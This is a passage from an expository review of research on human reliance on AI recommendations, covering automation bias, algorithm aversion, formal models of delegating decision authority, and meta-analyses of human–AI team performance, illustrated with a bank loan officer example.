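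The model leaves out the harm checking can do. If the officer wrongly overturns 3 per cent of the machine's correct recommendations, and each of those mistakes also costs $1,000, the bank loses $28.50 per case, almost all of the $30 it gained. The officer also doesn't know p or d. At the original figures, she would find an error in about one of every 33 files she checked, and would have roughly a one in five chance of finding none in fifty. Like Simon's house seller, she will probably use a rule of thumb ("open anything that looks odd") and adjust it when something goes wrong, so the inequality describes the pressures on that rule better than it describes her reasoning.

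### When to look: automation bias

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested whether people watch their instruments less closely when a computer also monitors those instruments. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had a computer that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this half that the computer could make mistakes, and said that the gauges and map were always right.

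The computer gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students who had the computer missed 41 per cent of these events, while students without it missed 3 per cent. Failing to act because the aid gives no prompt is an *omission error*. For six other events, the computer gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 65 per cent of the time. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six instructions, and only one student followed none. Following a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite contrary evidence, is a *commission error*. *Automation bias* covers both kinds of error.

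Over all 100 events, students with the computer averaged 88.7 correct responses and those without it averaged 83.7, according to Skitka's report. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, students without the computer outperformed those who had it, but this is true only of the events on which the computer failed. Having the computer led to about eleven more correct responses when it was right and about six fewer when it was wrong. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed event causes, which in an aircraft may be a great deal.

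The checking model fits some of this. About 6 per cent of the computer's instructions were wrong, and students who had come for course credit had little to lose by following a wrong one. Those who thought the computer gave more bad instructions tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), as expected if a higher p makes checking worthwhile. But cause and effect may run the other way, since students who checked more would also have noticed more bad instructions.

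In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Adding a partner, telling students that they must verify every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each one made no significant difference to either kind of error. Explaining the two errors beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but didn't reduce the number of unprompted events they missed. An order to check doesn't make checking easier or more useful, but a warning about typical errors may raise a person's estimate of p.

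Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire. Afterwards, the pilots said that the warning alone would not justify a shutdown.

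Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make airline pilots feel accountable in a simulator, and found no significant effect on performance. But pilots who reported feeling accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. People may check more when they feel they have more to lose personally. In that case, L is the loss a person feels, which an employer can't raise just by announcing that staff are accountable. Or careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable.

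### Whether to delegate: algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied people who refuse to use a machine that would outperform them. In the first of five studies, 361 participants played admissions officers at a business school and predicted how real students had ranked against their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Before the main task, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw how they had done, some saw the model's results, some saw both, and some saw neither. Each participant then chose once whether to be paid for their own next ten forecasts or the model's, at $1 for every forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

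Collins, in *An example data analysis*, recomputed the choices from the original data:

| What participants had seen | How many chose the model |
|---|---|
| Neither | 59 of 91 (65%) |
| Their own results | 57 of 90 (63%) |
| The model's results | 23 of 90 (26%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) |

Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by choosing the model and $1.38 by choosing themselves. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Seeing the model make mistakes lowered people's confidence in it, but seeing a human make larger mistakes mostly didn't lower their confidence in the human. This pattern, called *algorithm aversion*, also appeared when participants chose between the model and another person, so vanity doesn't fully explain it.

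Satisficing offers a partial explanation. To choose well, participants had to compare the model's errors with their own, but they may only have asked whether the model was good enough. A model that is off by 23 percentiles on average doesn't look good enough, even to someone who is off by 27. The confidence ratings suggest that something else also influenced the choice, because people who had seen the model's results were about equally confident in the model and the human, and most of them still chose the human.

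People who reject an algorithm's forecasts may want to keep some control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A loan officer who can adjust the interest rate by half a point might accept software that she would otherwise resist.

Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that participants in such experiments made only one delegation decision and never learned its consequences. In later experiments, people made many decisions about when to rely on an AI. They considered their own confidence, the AI's confidence and its overall accuracy, and in one study their reliance was close to the best possible.

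A bank manager who vividly remembers one terrible approval and must decide whether to automate all small loans is in much the same position as Dietvorst and colleagues' participants. A loan officer who handles forty files a day has more chance to learn, but only about some of the machine's errors. If she accepts a wrong approval, the borrower will eventually default, but if she accepts a wrong refusal of a bakery's application, nobody finds out whether the bakery would have repaid.

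### How much weight to give advice: algorithm appreciation

In Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, participants didn't have to choose between themselves and a machine. They made an estimate, received advice and could then revise. The measure was *weight on advice*:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 150 pounds, is then advised that he weighs 163, and changes the guess to 156, the guess has moved 6 of the 13 pounds toward the advice. The weight on advice is therefore 6/13, or 0.46. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it completely gives 1.

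In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight and all received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm weighted it at 0.45 on average, compared with 0.30 for those who believed it came from other people. The preference for algorithms also appeared in predictions of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). On average, 119 researchers, recruited largely through a professional society for the study of judgment, predicted that people in the attraction experiment would prefer human advice.

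These results are compatible with algorithm aversion, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Sixty-six per cent chose an algorithm's estimate over their own, almost the same share as among Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who had seen no results. The share rose to 88 per cent when the alternative was another participant's estimate, which may be because people trust their own estimates more than a stranger's.

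People can also appreciate an algorithm's advice and still use it too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates. If all the guesses are equally good and their errors are independent, participants should give their own guess 1/315 of the weight and the advice the rest. They gave the advice a weight of 0.34. They gave advice from one other person a weight of about 0.25, when the ideal is 0.5.

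In one experiment, seventy professionals in American national security gave less weight to all advice than 301 members of the public, which made their forecasts less accurate when the advice came from an algorithm. A loan officer with twenty years' experience may therefore be more likely than a trainee to reject good advice. But the experiment can't separate the effect of experience from the effects of other differences between security professionals and people who take online surveys.

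### What checking costs now

Generative AI has made recommendations easier to produce without making them equally easy to check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes this argument about scientific papers. To check whether a plausible text is reliable, a reader has to reconstruct its argument, and every later reader who wants to verify it has to repeat that work. Likewise, when a loan recommendation passes from the officer to her manager and then to an auditor, each of them has to do this work to check it.

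The effort of checking also depends on the kind of claim. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) contrasts chatbots, whose factual answers a user can quickly look up, with decision-support systems, whose outputs often can't be checked independently at the time of the decision. The officer can compare the bakery's reported profits with its tax return, but she can't look up whether it will default in 2029. She can check only the information and reasoning behind the prediction, which limits d however long she spends.

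Aids to checking seem to work more reliably when they reduce the effort it takes. In a review of research on AI advisers, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes sources, which make an answer easier to verify, from explanations, which may only make it feel complete. In one study it cites, explanations raised the perceived quality of responses, reduced follow-up questions and increased reliance on incorrect responses. An explanation can thus lower the officer's estimate of p without changing the true p. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and improved both error-checking and reliance in three domains. They would help the officer find the one file in ten that deserves a full check.

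Checks that take little effort are not always useful. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people continued to over-rely on chatbots even when they could check facts elsewhere, and that some verified an answer by asking the same chatbot again. Asking again takes almost no effort but will often repeat the error, so d is low. This makes useful checking hard to measure. *Alignment Debt* (2025) records whether people say they verify AI outputs and how many sources they consult, but an officer who reads three summaries generated from the same wrong accounts would score well on both measures.

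A check can also fail because warning signs were lost before the file reached the person checking it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI that summarises it accurately, a manager who turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive who approves it. Nobody makes an obvious mistake, but an important assumption gets lost along the way. Hill calls this *qualification attrition*. At the bank, "will probably repay if the supermarket across the road does not open" could become "will probably repay" by the time it reaches the officer. Hill offers this as a theory and hasn't measured how often it happens. Hill also infers that as analysis becomes easier to produce, deciding what deserves attention becomes relatively more important. This is Simon's problem of limited attention, with more material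 to read.

Lack of time can also make people ignore a machine's recommendation. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) note that doctors often dismiss AI tools that take too long to use or disrupt their work. They also criticise tools that present ready-made conclusions, because these compete with a doctor's own judgement and can reinforce errors such as settling on a diagnosis too early. A busy doctor may therefore reject good advice that takes five minutes to open and accept bad advice that is already on the screen. Both choices save time, so the same doctor can be prone to both underreliance and overreliance.

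### Is overreliance irrational?

Psychologists disagree about how to judge people's use of such shortcuts. Researchers in the "heuristics and biases" tradition of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman compare people's judgements with a standard such as logic or probability theory, and treat systematic departures as biases. Gerd Gigerenzer takes an "ecological" view, in which a shortcut is rational if it works well in the environment where people use it. On this view, following a good adviser is a sensible rule for someone who can't investigate everything. Steyvers and Kumar likewise observe that if an AI is more accurate than the person, always following it is a simple heuristic that improves performance. They add that this raises the question of why the person is involved, apart from ethical and legal reasons.

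Skitka's flight experiment partly supports both sides. A student who always did what the computer said would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, better than the average of 83.7 for students who worked alone. But a student who used the computer as an alarm, and glanced at the instruments before pressing anything, could have done better. The instruments were on the same screen, and the researchers had said that the instruments were always right.

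The students with the computer followed the moving target no better than the others and reported trying just as hard. These results give no evidence that they gained anything from skipping those glances in return for the errors, although the measures may have missed a small saving in effort.

The pilots' behaviour is even harder to explain on the ecological view. According to Mosier and colleagues, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. People who had deliberately skipped a check to save time would presumably know they had skipped it. What people say they will do is also a poor guide to their behaviour. In experiments with medical students, *Exploring bounded rationality in human-AI decision-making* (2025) found that mixed feelings about AI went with more moderate intentions to rely on it, but made no difference to how much the students actually relied on it.

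A sound shortcut can also become unsound. Suppose interest rates jump and the bank's model, fitted to ten years of low rates, starts to be wrong in 20 per cent of cases instead of 5. A check is now worth $24 to the officer, but if she stopped checking last year, she has no quick way to find out. With an occasional check, she learns something about p as well as about the file, a benefit that the simple model omits. This is a good reason to open a few files at random even when no single check seems worth the time.

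Specifying whose loss counts resolves much of the disagreement. An officer who accepts a recommendation because a check would cost her $8 and gain her $6 isn't irrational, though the bank loses by it. Training her to recognise automation bias would probably help the bank less than making checks cheaper or giving her a larger share of the loss. It seems fairer to call a pilot irrational if he shuts down an engine without consulting the indicators he himself considers necessary, and neither theory explains both cases well.

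### Could an ideal reasoner have done better?

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that an experiment can show people decided badly only if it gives them enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best decision. Participants need to know the possible answers, the possible states of the world, the scoring rule, and enough about how the information they see relates to the truth to calculate the probabilities. They should then be judged against the best decision available to them, not against what turned out to be true. Someone who carries an umbrella when rain is likely hasn't made a mistake if the day stays dry.

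Hullman and colleagues imagine a study in which people use a model's delay predictions to decide whether to book flights. The participants learn that the model is 80 per cent accurate, but not how often flights are delayed. Suppose the model is right about 80 per cent of delayed flights and 80 per cent of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, a prediction of delay is right 80 per cent of the time. If only a tenth are delayed, it is right 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31 per cent, of the time. A rational participant who doesn't know how often flights are delayed can't tell whether to follow the prediction, so the researchers can't call following it a bias.

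Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021, to see how common the problem is. Their framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven of these gave participants enough information in every condition. Three more did so in some conditions, 25 did so in none, and four were too unclear to classify. Only seven of the 39 clearly scored decisions by the same rule they used to reward participants.

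The classic experiments do better than most of these on some points. Skitka and colleagues' students knew that the instruments were infallible, so an ideal reasoner would have followed them whenever they contradicted the computer. It is less clear how much attention the gauges deserved compared with the moving target, so missing an event is harder to judge than following a wrong instruction. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants how they would be paid, and those who saw both the model's results and their own could compare the two across 15 examples. Those who saw only the model's results could not make this comparison, so their choice is weaker evidence of a bias.

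In their first experiment, Logg and colleagues didn't tell participants how many estimates the advice was based on. Without that number, one can't calculate the right weight to give the advice, and 0.45 might be too high or too low for what participants knew. The comparison with 0.30 still shows that the label changed people's behaviour. Hullman and colleagues accept such comparisons and object only to the further claim that one group decided badly. The later experiment, in which participants were told that the advice was based on 314 estimates, comes much closer to meeting their standard.

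Hullman and colleagues argue that a researcher who counts on participants' existing knowledge is partly testing whether they happen to share the researcher's beliefs. This is their answer to the objection that real decisions are vague too, and that people at work rely on what they already know. They use the ideal reasoner as a benchmark to help locate errors, without assuming that people are rational. A person may start from the wrong base rate, misread the display, draw the wrong inference from it, or choose badly despite having the right beliefs.

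The same standard applies when a bank reviews its officers. If overreliance means following the machine when it is wrong, even an ideal officer will over-rely in one case out of twenty when the machine is right 95 per cent of the time and she has no useful way to check it. Before the bank blames an officer for refusing the bakery a loan, it has to show that the file and what she knew about the machine's error rate gave her good enough reason to lend.

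## When do formal models give the decision to the person, the machine or both?

A bank that expects its officers to check less as its software improves can account for this when choosing who makes the final decision. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) showed how in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* by adding an AI to Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 model of formal and real authority. In their model, the employer wants both good decisions and a worker who keeps gathering information, and these aims can conflict.

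### An employer, a worker and an AI

The employer has to pick one of several projects without knowing which is which. At the bank, the projects are possible answers to the bakery's application. The officer might prefer to lend the full $40,000, which helps her branch reach its target, while the bank might do best by lending $25,000 with a guarantor. Some other answers would be so bad for both of them that neither would choose at random.

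| Answer | Bank gets | Officer gets |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's favourite | αB | b |
| The bank's favourite | B | βb |
| A bad loan | A large loss | A large loss |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The *congruence parameters* α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how far the two sides' interests agree. If α is 0.9, the bank gets 90 per cent of its best possible payoff when the officer's preferred option is chosen.

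The bank first gives the decision right to either the officer or the AI. The officer then chooses how hard to work. Her effort, e, is the probability that she learns what the answers are worth, and it costs her g(e). The AI learns this with probability E, at no extra cost. The one without the decision right then reports its findings, and the other chooses an answer. The report can omit findings but can't misstate them.

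If the officer decides, she picks her own favourite when she has learned enough and otherwise takes the AI's suggestion, if it has one:

- Bank: eαB + (1 − e)EB
- Officer: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

If the AI decides, it picks the bank's favourite when it can, and the officer's findings matter only when it can't:

- Bank: EB + (1 − E)eαB
- Officer: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

An officer who decides gains b by learning the answer, but gives up the Eβb she could have expected from the AI's suggestion. An officer who only backs up the AI gains b when the AI fails, which happens with probability 1 − E. She works until the last bit of effort costs as much as it brings in:

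- g′(e) = (1 − Eβ)b if she decides
- g′(e) = (1 − E)b if the AI decides

Since β is at most 1, she never works harder when the AI decides, and she works less if β is below 1. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". A higher E reduces her effort whether she or the AI decides, so letting her keep the decision right only partly protects it.

### A worked example

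Let B = 100, b = 1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, and let the officer's disutility of effort be g(e) = e²/2, so that g′(e) = e. Her effort is then 1 − 0.5E if she decides and 1 − E if the AI does.

| AI's chance of learning the answer (E) | Her effort if she decides | Bank's payoff | Her effort if the AI decides | Bank's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 90 | – | – |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 80 | 0.6 | 72.4 |
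| 0.9 | 0.55 | 90.0 | 0.1 | 90.9 |

At E = 0.4, an officer who decides earns the bank 0.8 × 90 = 72 from what she learns and 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 8 from the AI's suggestions. The total of 80 is 10 less than the bank would earn without the AI, even though the software is free, its reports are always correct and the officer can overrule it. The bank loses because she does less of her own work and relies instead on a fallback that fails 60 per cent of the time.

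Subtracting one of the bank's payoffs from the other shows that the AI should decide when

(1 − E) × α × (effort if the AI decides) > (α − E) × (effort if she decides).

With these numbers, that happens once E exceeds 0.875. The closed-form condition printed in the working paper inverts the ratio of the two efforts. Applied here, it would give the AI the decision at every value of E, which would lower the bank's payoff by 7.6 when E is 0.4. At 0.875 the bank would still do slightly better without AI, because its payoff doesn't get back to 90 until E reaches about 0.89.

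The example is extreme in that an officer without an AI learns everything. Suppose instead that she cares less about the outcome, with b = 0.6. Without an AI, she learns the answer 60 per cent of the time and earns the bank 54. An AI with E = 0.4 raises the bank's earnings to 64.0 if she decides and 59.4 if the AI decides, so the bank should now buy the AI and leave the decision with her.

### Four kinds of AI

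Athey and colleagues sort the AIs that an employer might want by who decides and by whether the employer wants the best AI available.

| Type | Who decides | What the employer wants from the AI | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | AI | As reliable and unbiased as possible | The AI is nearly perfect |
| Augmentation | Worker | As reliable and unbiased as possible | The AI is fairly weak, interests agree, and effort responds little to the AI |
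| Unreliable | AI | Less reliable than it could be | The AI is fairly strong, interests conflict, and effort responds a lot |
| Antagonistic | Worker | Biased towards answers the worker dislikes | The AI is fairly weak, interests agree, and effort responds a lot |

The antagonistic type can benefit the bank. Suppose the officer has b = 0.6, the AI has E = 0.4, and the AI suggests an answer worth 80 to the bank but only a tenth of b to her. She works harder to avoid having to use it (0.576 instead of 0.48), and the bank gets 65.4 instead of 64.0. The model assumes that she does not resign. If she did, the bank might lose more than the 1.4 it gained.

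The case for an unreliable AI depends heavily on the shape of the effort cost function. If effort e costs e²/2, the bank's payoff either rises throughout or falls and then rises as E increases, so the bank wants either the best AI it can get or none. A deliberately mediocre AI makes sense only if the function has a different shape. The paper offers no evidence about its shape in any workplace.

There is better evidence that people make less effort when they see confident AI predictions, as Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. The employer could then let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and give people the uncertain ones, which is a form of routing. Agarwal and colleagues found that also showing people the AI's predictions added negligible benefit.

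### Could the bank pay for effort instead?

In Athey and colleagues' model, the bank motivates the officer only through the decision right and the quality of the AI. A bank could also pay her for correct decisions, but Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show why this gets more expensive as the AI improves. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, and a worker who makes effort e corrects a proportion e of its errors. Effort again costs the worker e²/2, and each correct answer earns her R. Effort changes the result only when the AI is wrong, so the worker chooses e = pR. To get an effort of 0.5, the employer has to pay 10 per correct answer if the AI errs in 5 per cent of cases, and 50 if it errs in 1 per cent.

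Yin and colleagues prove that the required pay grows without limit as p approaches zero, under any rule that rewards only accuracy. Random spot checks don't solve this, because a worker who accepted everything would pass nearly all of them. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, reports that firms may therefore prefer a less reliable AI, similar to Athey and colleagues' unreliable type. According to the summary, firms also do better with an AI whose weaknesses are predictable, because people then know where to look.

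Yin and colleagues propose planting test cases in which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong and paying workers a bonus for catching them. If 5 per cent of cases are tests and the bonus is 10, effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, however rarely the AI makes a real mistake. The bonuses cost only 0.25 per case on average, because the employer pays them on few cases. This works only if workers cannot tell the tests from ordinary cases and the employer knows the right answers. A bank could use old applications on which someone later caught the software's mistake. These would mostly be bad approvals, since wrong refusals rarely come to light.

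This addresses the effort problem better than making the AI worse does. It does not settle whether an officer who makes the effort will correctly combine her own findings with the AI's.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who works hard and knows how accurate she and the AI are. Her one mistake is to treat the AI's recommendation as independent of her own information, even though both draw partly on the same evidence. Psychologists call this *correlation neglect*.

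Their medical example shows how much independence matters. One person in a thousand has a disease. A doctor and an AI each flag 70 per cent of the people who have it and 1 per cent of those who don't. After one flag, the chance of disease is 6.5 per cent. After two independent flags, it is 83.1 per cent. But if the AI reads the same X-ray the doctor used and always gives the same answer as the doctor, the chance after two flags is still 6.5 per cent, and a doctor who ignores the correlation will believe it is 83.1 per cent.

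Suppose the officer at the bank has to estimate the bakery's profit next year, and the bank's loss is the square of her error. The *precision* of a source is one divided by the variance of its error. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows about bakeries, τH that of the officer's own information and τA that of the AI's. The precisions of independent sources add up, and the expected loss from combining them properly is one divided by the total. The expected loss is therefore 1/(τ₀ + τH) if the officer decides alone and 1/(τ₀ + τA) if the AI does.

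The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the officer already has. An ideal officer uses only the new part of the AI's information, whose precision is

(1 − λ)² / (1/τA − λ²/τH).

She can never do worse than either source alone, because ignoring one of them is always an option. As long as she has some evidence that the AI lacks, she does better than the AI. An officer who neglects the overlap adds the whole of τA, and her expected loss is

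1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ₀ + τH + τA.

The first term is what she would lose if the sources really were independent, and the second is the penalty for the overlap. With τ₀ = τH = 1 and λ = ½, the expected losses are as follows:

| AI's precision (τA) | Officer alone | AI alone | Officer with AI, neglecting overlap | Ideal officer with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.480 | 0.467 |
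| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.429 |
| 1.41 | 0.500 | 0.414 | 0.414 | 0.393 |
| 1.8 | 0.500 | 0.357 | 0.388 | 0.355 |

When the AI is as precise as the officer, the two together do better than either alone, even though she combines their information badly. When the AI is about 1.41 times as precise as she is, it does as well alone as the two do together. It still lacks 29 per cent of her evidence at that level, so she has something to add, but above it the bank does better without her because combining the information badly loses more than her evidence adds.

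When τA is 1.8, the AI already has 90 per cent of the officer's evidence. An ideal officer would give her own estimate about 6 per cent of the weight, just enough to include what the AI has missed. An officer who neglects the overlap double-counts the shared evidence and gives her own estimate 26 per cent. Here that moves her too far from the AI's answer, although people usually associate double-counting with trusting a machine too much.

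The general threshold above which the AI alone beats the officer with the AI is

τA = [τH − 2λτ₀ + √((τH − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτH(τ₀ + τH))] / 4λ.

Overlap also determines whether the officer and the AI should ever work together. If overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps her. At λ = 0.6, with the other values as before, an AI with a precision below 0.4 makes her decisions worse, one between 0.4 and 1.21 improves them, and one above 1.21 should decide alone. Above λ = 0.75, the officer should decide alone until the AI's precision exceeds hers, after which the AI should decide alone.

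Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. The second condition matters a lot because an officer who learns to ask "what does the AI know that I don't?" moves towards the last column of the table. The first condition isn't guaranteed either. If much of what matters about the bakery never enters a database, for example, the AI may not get enough information to reach the threshold for automation. Amin and colleagues also suggest training AI to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap.

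Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest that Amin and colleagues' model leaves out another common mistake. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study responded too little to AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. The officer in the model knows both precisions exactly and misjudges only the overlap, so the model's threshold may be wrong for real officers.

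### What the models take as known

Athey and colleagues assume that everyone knows E. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that people judge an AI by features of a task that are relevant to humans. If so, an officer who has seen the software write a polished summary of the accounts might wrongly expect it to predict defaults well. In the worked example with b = 1, suppose E is 0.4 but she believes it is 0.9. If she decides, her effort falls to 0.55 and the bank gets 67.5 instead of 80. If the AI decides, her effort falls to 0.1 and the bank gets 45.4 instead of 72.4. The bank loses much more when the AI decides because she then thinks she is hardly needed.

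The basic model also assumes that the AI picks what is best for the bank. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on the economics of delegation to argue that delegating a decision is efficient only when the two sides' preferences are close. Athey and colleagues' extension for biased AI shows the effect of a mismatch. Suppose E is 0.9 but the AI was trained on the wrong target, so its preferred answers are worth 70 to the bank instead of 100, while their value to the officer is unchanged. The bank then gets 63.9 if the AI decides and 77.9 if the officer does, so it should return the decision to her even though the AI finds its preferred answer just as often as before.

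Misaligned interests can also make it unwise to give a person more information. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models an employer who designs a prediction algorithm and then either acts on its output or delegates to someone with private information and different preferences. Delegating is best only if the employer would make the same yes-or-no choice with that person's information. The most informative algorithm isn't always the best one, and keeping a human in the loop can lead to worse decisions than using no human or no algorithm. The bank may therefore have to choose the software and the decision-maker together, since a prediction that helps one officer may make it easier for another to justify lending to her friends.

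Factors other than accuracy may also matter. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that people made separate judgements about how much work an AI should do, how closely humans should stay involved, and who should have authority over consequential decisions. These judgements partly reflected how much people valued taking part in the activity. At E = 0.9 in the worked example, the AI's advantage is 0.9 out of a possible 100, so a small benefit from having a person decide would reverse the result. The models by Athey and colleagues and by Amin and colleagues also leave out the baker, who may want a hearing as well as the right answer.

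### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

Both models also assume that the bank divides authority only once. In practice it can hand over a decision, watch what happens and take it back.

In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that an AI agent's errors cluster, because a wrong claim stays in its working context and misleads the agent at its next step. They tested this on records of coding agents and on a benchmark of multi-step tasks. In both, a statistical model that took recent errors into account predicted later ones better than one that ignored them, although the coding test included only 52 incidents.

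Yan and colleagues then simulated a project in which a person can take control, check the AI's work and hand control back, with a penalty each time. A computer learned a policy of taking over more urgently after a burst of errors and returning control as those errors became less recent. When the AI started in control, the person was in charge 0.9 per cent of the time if errors clustered at half the baseline strength, 46.4 per cent at the baseline and 73.6 per cent at one and a half times the baseline. The learned policy did better than leaving either the AI or the person in charge. But they assumed that checking reduces later errors and that the supervisor sees each error as it happens. A bank may not find out that a loan is bad for two years, by which time the software could have approved thousands more.

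Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, adjusts authority by degrees. The action taken is a weighted average,

action = w × (AI's recommendation) + (1 − w) × (reference recommendation),

where the reference comes from a process that the organisation has already validated, and w, between 0 and 1, is the AI's authority. At each step the method updates its beliefs about hidden conditions, such as whether the market is calm or in crisis, using Bayes' rule. It then chooses w by weighing the expected gain against several penalties, with an eye to later steps as well. One penalty is w multiplied by a measure called *Belief-at-Risk*, which rises when beliefs are uncertain, when they have just changed and when the likely losses are large. If the estimated chance of a crisis has just jumped from 10 to 50 per cent, Belief-at-Risk is about half as high again as if the estimate had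 been 50 per cent all along. The AI's stated confidence has no direct effect on w, which is sensible given how poorly such statements can match its accuracy.

Dixon tested the method on simulated investments, averaging 500 runs for each kind of AI:

| Simulated AI | Annual growth, reference alone | AI alone | Adjusted authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
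| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

Adjusting authority prevents most of the harm from a bad or failing AI, but captures only a third of the available gain from a perfect one. Dixon also compared this method with five simpler rules, such as a fixed weight or a confidence threshold. It scored best for fragile, improving and high-quality AI, while a rule that shrank towards the reference did slightly better when the AI was always poor. The comparison favours the method because the score penalised the same kinds of risk and intervention that the method is designed to limit. On investment performance alone, its average rank was the same as the confidence threshold's.

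A test on historical market data is more worrying. As Dixon improved the quality of the AI's evidence, the rule raised the AI's authority from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended, but the investments' return relative to risk (the Sharpe ratio) fell from 1.54 to −0.08.

Applying it to the bakery would also take some adaptation. A bank can average two loan amounts, but not "approve" and "refuse". The reference recommendation would presumably come from the officer, but Dixon's model doesn't include a worker whose effort depends on how much authority the AI has. If the bank gave the software a weight of 0.76 in June and cut it to 0.26 in September, the bank would then need careful work from officers who had had little reason to be careful over the summer.

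## Does giving a person the last word improve on the machine in experiments?

In Amin and colleagues' model, an officer with the last word can do better or worse than the software alone, depending on what information she has that the software lacks and how well she combines it with the software's output. Psychologists and computer scientists have run hundreds of experiments on this, asking people to label pictures, answer exam questions or spot fake reviews with a machine's advice. On average, the advice improved people's answers. But when the machine alone did better than people alone, people with the last word tended to do worse than the machine alone.

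### Two ways to score a team

Suppose a bank tests its officers on 100 old loan applications. Officers alone judge 70 correctly, the software alone judges 80 correctly, and officers who see the software's recommendation judge 76 correctly. This is *augmentation*, which means that person and machine together do better than the person alone. *Synergy* would require them to do better than either alone, which here means judging more than 80 correctly. If the bank tested its officers only with and without the software, it would see that the software helps them but not that the software does better on its own.

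Some experiments measure accuracy, others the size of errors or the quality of a text. To combine them, researchers convert each difference into a common unit called *Hedges' g*:

g ≈ (team's average score − comparison's average score) / standard deviation of scores

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and g includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points and a g of −0.2 is a loss of 2 points.

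### The experiments of 2020 to 2023

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the usual starting point. It reviews experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers found, 74 qualified, and they reported 106 experiments and 370 effects.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
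|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, all tasks | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy, person better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy, AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of answers, such as approving or refusing the bakery's loan. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as the letter explaining the refusal. Only 34 effects came from creation tasks, and their average could easily be zero. The review therefore gives good evidence that creation tasks go better than decision tasks, but only weak evidence that they produce synergy.

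People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, so the review is mostly about AI-assisted decisions and contains little about vetoes or routing.

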